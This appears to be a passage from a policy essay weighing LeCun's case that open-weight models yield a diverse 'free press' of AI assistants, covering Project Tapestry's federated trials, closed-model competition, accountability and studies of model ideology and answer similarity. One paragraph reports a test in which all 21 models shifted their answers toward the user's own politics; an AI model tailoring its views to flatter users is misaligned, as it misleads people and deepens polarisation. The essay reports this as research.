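At any point, a participant can fine-tune the shared model into an assistant that it owns. Christopher Nguyễn of the company Aitomatic, who helped organise the workshop, called the aim "anti-capture". He meant that no participant should lose what it has built because someone else changed their business model. He wanted the system's design to guarantee this, because promises can be broken. Developers who relied on Meta to keep its main models open had no such guarantee.

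The project has run one set of trials, which ended on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. The partners included Monash University in Australia and BharatGen, the Indian national effort that LeCun has cited as a model already in use. BharatGen joined even though it can train models by itself, which gives some support to his view that countries working alone will not be among the leaders.

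In the trials, merging the sites' weights half as often, with the same total amount of training, made the result about a third worse. Unequal hardware also reduced the exchange between sites. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. In a federation meant to include poorer countries, such differences would be much larger, and the participants with the fewest chips might have the least influence on the shared model. The system coped well with interruptions, however, because each site kept training when another dropped out.

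The most awkward finding for LeCun was that further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. A model might give a typically Indian answer to a questionnaire about family duty and then advise a user much as it did before. People ask assistants for advice far more often than they give them questionnaires, so the training failed on the more important measure. This was one early trial, however, and it doesn't show that the gap can't be closed. The AI Alliance reported the result openly and made closing the gap a goal of the next stage, planned for September to November.

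Keeping data local also does not guarantee privacy, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reveal them later. In the AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, Dean Wampler of IBM, who helps lead the technical design, counted this among the hard problems.

Tapestry is a long way from supplying the world's assistants. It planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026, and a model to rival the leading ones no earlier than the summer of 2027, if it can find the computing power, data and money. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical website, the work group on base models is to start with an existing open-weight model and move to one owned by the consortium later. Until that move, the project inherits the choices of whichever company trained the first model.

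If Tapestry succeeds, it will answer Goertzel better than Meta's releases do, since the participants will own the shared model and help to shape it. Somebody will still have to decide which contributions to merge. The AI Alliance proposes central technical integration under "globally trusted governance", but it has not yet settled who will govern or how they will resolve disputes. For example, India and Pakistan might submit updates that describe Kashmir differently. A newspaper reader can compare two accounts, but merging the updates would blend them into one model. Each country could restore its own account in its own assistant, but everyone else would get the blend. LeCun told the VivaTech audience that Tapestry brings together the views of different assistants, just as a plural press contributes to a balanced picture, but it would be closer to a news agency whose reports many papers rewrite.

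### Competition between closed assistants

A critic could agree that the public needs many assistants but deny that they must be open. Newspapers are diverse because rival owners publish them, and AI assistants have rival owners too. In October 2026 Lambert ranked Meta's closed Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks, and about level with the leading models from OpenAI and Google. A customer who dislikes one company's assistant can therefore choose among at least three others of similar quality. Businesses can also customise a closed model, and Hall and his colleagues found that a few words of instruction made its political answers seem less slanted.

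LeCun's account of why companies avoid giving offence helps explain why closed competitors might all offer the same views. His reply that people will only help to improve an open platform doesn't show that they will. If four firms sell to the same broad public, they all have reason to give similar, cautious answers. A small publication can survive on readers whom the large ones ignore, but a firm that has spent billions on a model needs a larger audience. Open weights lower the cost of serving small audiences, such as the Kannada speakers served by Kan-LLaMA.

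The American block on Fable and Mythos 5 gives LeCun a stronger argument. Competition protects customers against one company's decision, but a government can give orders to every company in its territory. Someone in France or Senegal who could choose among four American assistants would lose access to all of them if the US government restricted them together. No government can cut off access to weights that people have already downloaded, although it could stop the release of new ones.

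Open models can also help people who never use them. Kimi K3 put pressure on closed developers by offering similar quality at a much lower price, and Amodei grants that open weights strengthen competition. The objection succeeds against LeCun's claim that openness is the *only* way to have a choice of assistants, at least for people in rich countries who speak a major language. It does not hold for people whose language is unprofitable to support or whose access depends on a foreign government.

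### Polarisation and accountability

Fridman's suggestion that voters on the left and right might each have their own model raises the objection that, if open models do produce thousands of assistants, each fitted to the values of one group, people might consult only the one that reflects their own views. LeCun's own example of science suggests why this would be harmful. Scientists reach a consensus because they read and attack one another's work, but two groups that each consult their own assistant would never have to do so.

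LeCun replies that every assistant should keep to a shared minimum of guardrails. This addresses dangerous or abusive answers but not division, because two polite and harmless assistants can still give their users incompatible accounts of an election. He has also said that he shares Fridman's belief that people are fundamentally good, and that AI will make them smarter as the printing press did. But the press spread the pamphlets of Europe's religious wars as well as knowledge, so the comparison is less reassuring than he intends.

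Hall's survey gives more reason for hope, since people who prefer unslanted answers may not choose a partisan assistant if they recognise it as one. But a school, an employer or a government may choose for them.

The free press also has safeguards against error that fine-tuned models may lack. A newspaper usually has a named editor and a publisher whom people can sue for defamation. It prints the same article for all its readers, so rivals can find its mistakes, and it can publish a correction where those readers will see it. The maker of a fine-tuned model may use a pseudonym. The model answers each user privately, so critics can't read what it told other people, and no correction will reach a person who has already acted on a bad answer. If it defames somebody, the victim may not know whether to blame the company that trained the base model, the group that altered it or the firm that runs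 it.

A closed assistant has an owner whom everyone can identify, so by this standard it is more like a newspaper than an anonymous open assistant is. LeCun could reply that press freedom has always covered anonymous pamphlets as well as newspapers, and that many open assistants will have owners too. For example, a public body that runs a national assistant can answer for it in court and in parliament. Tapestry's record of contributions would also let an investigator trace a change in the shared model to whoever submitted it, which users of most closed models cannot do. But the record would not cover the changes each participant later makes to its own copy, and LeCun expects most of the differences in political opinion to come from those changes.

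## Evidence on whether open models make assistants more diverse

LeCun's argument rests on four claims that researchers can test: that people depend on a few assistants, that models reflect their makers' outlook, that models from different makers give different answers, and that retraining an open model changes its answers.

### Where people get their information

Very few people yet rely on AI assistants for news. For the 2026 edition of the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, the polling company YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Ten per cent used an assistant for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called it their main source, according to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Even in the youngest age group, weekly use was 17%. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 2% of US adults often got news from assistants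 and 7% sometimes did.

LeCun's forecast covers all information, and people use assistants more for other subjects than for news. Across six countries in 2025, 24% of people used AI in a given week to get information, while 6% used it for news, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). In *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), the OECD's AI team estimated from web traffic that the share of people visiting the main assistants in 37 countries rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later.

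A third of people who use assistants for news also ask them whether a news source is reliable, and this use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. In 27 markets, 9% of people used assistants for news, but only 4% always or often clicked through to the original source. These figures are self-reported. If they are accurate, a slanted assistant could affect what its users think of newspapers they never read.

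The choice of assistants is narrow. The OECD's team counted visitors to only ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, because almost everyone who used another assistant also used one of these. In October 2026 these three, all closed, received 93% of web visits to the seven largest assistants, and ChatGPT alone received 56.6%, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, had 3.5%. Momentic, a marketing agency, did not count use through apps. It also left out Meta AI and Chinese assistants such as Doubao and Qwen, and including them would lower all these shares.

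ChatGPT's share of visits has fallen from 78% in July 2025, but the gains went to Gemini and Claude. DeepSeek's share has hardly moved since August 2025. Users have therefore spread out over the past year mainly because closed products competed, which is some evidence against LeCun's claim that only openness can bring variety. The three leading assistants may still tell people much the same things.

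### Whether models carry their makers' outlook

The most thorough evidence on this comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a study they first released in 2024. They tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. Instead of asking for opinions, which models give inconsistently, they examined how the models described people:

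1. They asked a model to describe one of 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, and gave no hint that they were interested in its attitude.
2. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".
3. They repeated this in each of the United Nations' six official languages that the model supported.
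4. They tagged each person with the causes he or she supported or opposed, using 61 tags, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

Western models were more favourable than models from Arab countries to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures more than xAI's Grok did, and Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia than Alibaba's Qwen was.

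This supports LeCun's premise that no assistant is neutral, and it lends some support to the French worry about foreign control. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the makers. The same model gave different assessments in different languages, so the comparison between Chinese and American models mixes the effects of country and language. The researchers did not try to identify the causes. Twelve of the 19 models had open weights, but the study grouped them by region and language, so it can't show whether openness mattered.

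One of the researchers, Tijl De Bie, compares AI to the press, as LeCun does. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, quotes him as saying that journalism "is not and cannot be value-neutral" and that democracies responded by protecting press freedom. De Bie proposes a similar "freedom of AI", but would secure it through regulation against monopolies and oligopolies. Someone can therefore accept the comparison and choose competition policy over open weights.

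### Open and closed models on the same questions

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, found little sign that open models are spread more widely across the political spectrum than closed ones, as they should be if openness by itself produced political variety. They asked 30 open and 13 closed models American survey questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration, ten times each. To score a model, they subtracted the share of Republican answers from the share of Democratic ones, then reduced the result if the answers were inconsistent. A model that always gave the Democratic answer scored 1. One that gave six Democratic, two Republican and two neutral answers would have a raw lean of 0.4 but a final score of about 0.05.

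Scores between 0 and 0.4 counted as centre-left, which described 43% of the open models and 45% of the closed ones. More of the remaining open models were centre-right than left (35% against 22%), while the remaining closed models were split evenly between the two. None of these differences was statistically significant, and there were so few closed models that moving one to another category would change that group's figures by at least seven percentage points. Open and closed models differed more clearly in how often they gave a usable answer (76% of the time against 45%), perhaps because commercial developers train their products to avoid political opinions.

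*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), a larger and newer comparison, had similar results. Barmettler gave 66 models, 26 of them open, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters choose a party, with questions such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage. He compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All 66 models fell within a small area to the left of the parliament's centre, and neither openness nor country of origin predicted a model's position within it. The leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more closely (92.3%) than politicians from the same party did (88.6%). Barmettler calls this a "diversity illusion", because the many products on the market differed very little in politics.

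Barmettler's results may differ from those of Buyl and colleagues because the two studies covered different topics. He asked every model in German about Swiss policy, a subject on which the Chinese government has little reason to impose a view. Chinese and American models may well agree about a Swiss minimum wage but disagree about Hong Kong. Buyl's findings are therefore more relevant to a government worried about foreign propaganda, and Barmettler's to a voter who wants a range of advice on domestic policy.

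Barmettler also found that the models differed much more when he asked them to vote in 48 real Swiss referendums. Given short official summaries in German, Llama 4 voted yes on 65% of the proposals and Grok on 6%. Grok rejected progressive and conservative proposals at nearly the same rate, so its votes favored the status quo rather than a political side. Llama's answers also depended heavily on the language, with yes votes on 54% of the proposals in French and 94% in Italian. Such differences increase the measured variety, but an Italian speaker gains nothing from an assistant that approves almost every proposal.

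Open models also seem easier to sway. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on pairs of questions that differed only in which side's preferred term they used, as questions about the "estate tax" and the "death tax" would. Changing the term reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones, though the open models may simply have been less capable. Closed models can be swayed too, and Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (2026) describes a test in which all 21 models shifted their answers towards the user's own politics. Two voters could therefore get different opinions from the same assistant without either encountering a view they disagreed with.

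### How similar the answers are

Other researchers have compared what models write when there is no correct answer. They usually measure similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the program assigned (1, 0) to "time is a river", (0.96, 0.28) to "time flows like a stream" and (0.6, −0.8) to "time is a thief". To compare two texts, researchers multiply the first numbers together, multiply the second numbers together, and add the results. The river and the stream score 0.96, and the river and the thief score 0.6. A score of 1 means the two lists match. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same once the program has scaled each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1.

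Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used this method on more than 70 open and closed models and reported 25 of them in detail. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. Answers from DeepSeek-V3, which has open weights, were on average 81% similar to those from OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, so being open did not make them distinctive. When asked to advertise a phone case, both models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers suggested that developers may share sources of data or train on text that other models wrote, but could not confirm either explanation.

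Those percentages are less alarming than they sound. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to zero. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued that this baseline was too low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, half of the pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, which the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The lower end of the 71% to 82% range is therefore roughly what one would expect from models with different ideas.

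Schaeffer and colleagues did not explain the whole effect. Answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. They also reexamined 2,150 of the original metaphors about time, all from 43 open-weight models, and found that 90.2% compared time to a river, versus 80.5% in their own sample from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. The models and the wording of the request differed, so this doesn't prove that open models are more uniform, but the 43 open models did not produce many different metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, and users of closed models can change their prompts too.

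Neither study had answers from people to compare with. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) did. It used 390 requests in 13 languages, and about three volunteers had already answered each request. All 23 models had open weights, and they came from five families, including Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Average similarity was 0.857 between repeated answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave more similar answers than the people did. The other eight all included a very small model that wrote gibberish in some languages.

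The gap between 0.857 and 0.750 is modestly encouraging for LeCun's argument, since consulting a second model brings more variety than asking the first one again. The comparison with people is less secure because the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which can affect the scores. Davey and colleagues checked the effect of length and tried other embeddings, but only for repeated answers from one model. The gap between models and people persisted in those checks.

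Their other main finding is less favourable to LeCun's argument. The better a model was at translating into a language, the more uniform its answers in that language tended to be, compared with people's. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. LeCun's favourite examples are groups that improve a model's command of a neglected language, and this result suggests that such improvements may come with less varied answers.

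All three studies are weak evidence about political viewpoints. Two models could both describe time as a river and still disagree about immigration. Embeddings also depend heavily on subject matter, so essays for and against the death penalty may score as very similar. Barmettler's measure of agreement on policy is more relevant to the comparison with a free press, but it too covers only models as their developers released them. LeCun expects most of the variety to come later, when other groups retrain those models.

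### What retraining changes

Retraining is more promising if a model acquires its views during post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites a study by Bladon and Bent which found that much of a model's geopolitical bias comes from post-training. Barmettler cites research by Faulborn and colleagues in which base models started near the political centre and fine-tuning moved them to the left. A group that fine-tunes the base model rather than the finished assistant can therefore avoid much of the developer's slant.

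The study by Buyl and colleagues included Silma, a Saudi company's fine-tuned version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. On the study's main scale, which runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, Silma was at the conservative extreme and Google's Gemini was near the other end. Gemma and Gemini are different models, and Silma answered partly in Arabic, which moves most models toward the conservative end. Even so, building on Google's weights did not tie Silma to Google's outlook.

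Companies have also retrained models to remove censorship. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. But Perplexity chose the subjects itself, and a developer can only correct omissions it thinks to look for, so a retrained model may still describe less famous events the way its first developer preferred.

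Fine-tuning does not always change the behaviour that matters. Project Tapestry found that cultural training changed a model's survey answers but little else. This may be partly because of how developers collect preferences. They usually show people several answers and ask which is best, so people can't choose a view that none of the answers expresses. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. They then prompted models to offer deliberately different answers, collected almost 200,000 comparisons from people, and published them as the Community Alignment dataset. Any group with an open model can use this data to train an assistant closer to its members' preferences.

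Owners of closed models can also allow some retraining. Researchers have fine-tuned both a small Llama model and GPT-3.5, which is closed, to take distinct ideological positions. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model depends on the owner's continued permission, whereas Perplexity needed none from DeepSeek. Still, the experiment shows that people can change a model's political outlook without open weights.

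### Whether retrained models reach users

Retrained versions of open models add to public debate only if people use them, and none has a large share of the traffic that Momentic measures. DeepSeek's visitors use the company's own assistant, which keeps the choices its developer made. Perplexity, which has adapted open models for its own service, comes closest to what LeCun describes. In October 2026 it had 0.8% of visits to the seven largest assistants, and its traffic had fallen by 60% in a year.

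Momentic's ranking includes only assistants with more than about 50 million web visits a month. An assistant for Kannada speakers could serve them well without coming near that number. The ranking also leaves out the retrained open models that schools, hospitals and businesses put inside their own websites. People may use these models every day without knowing whose they are.
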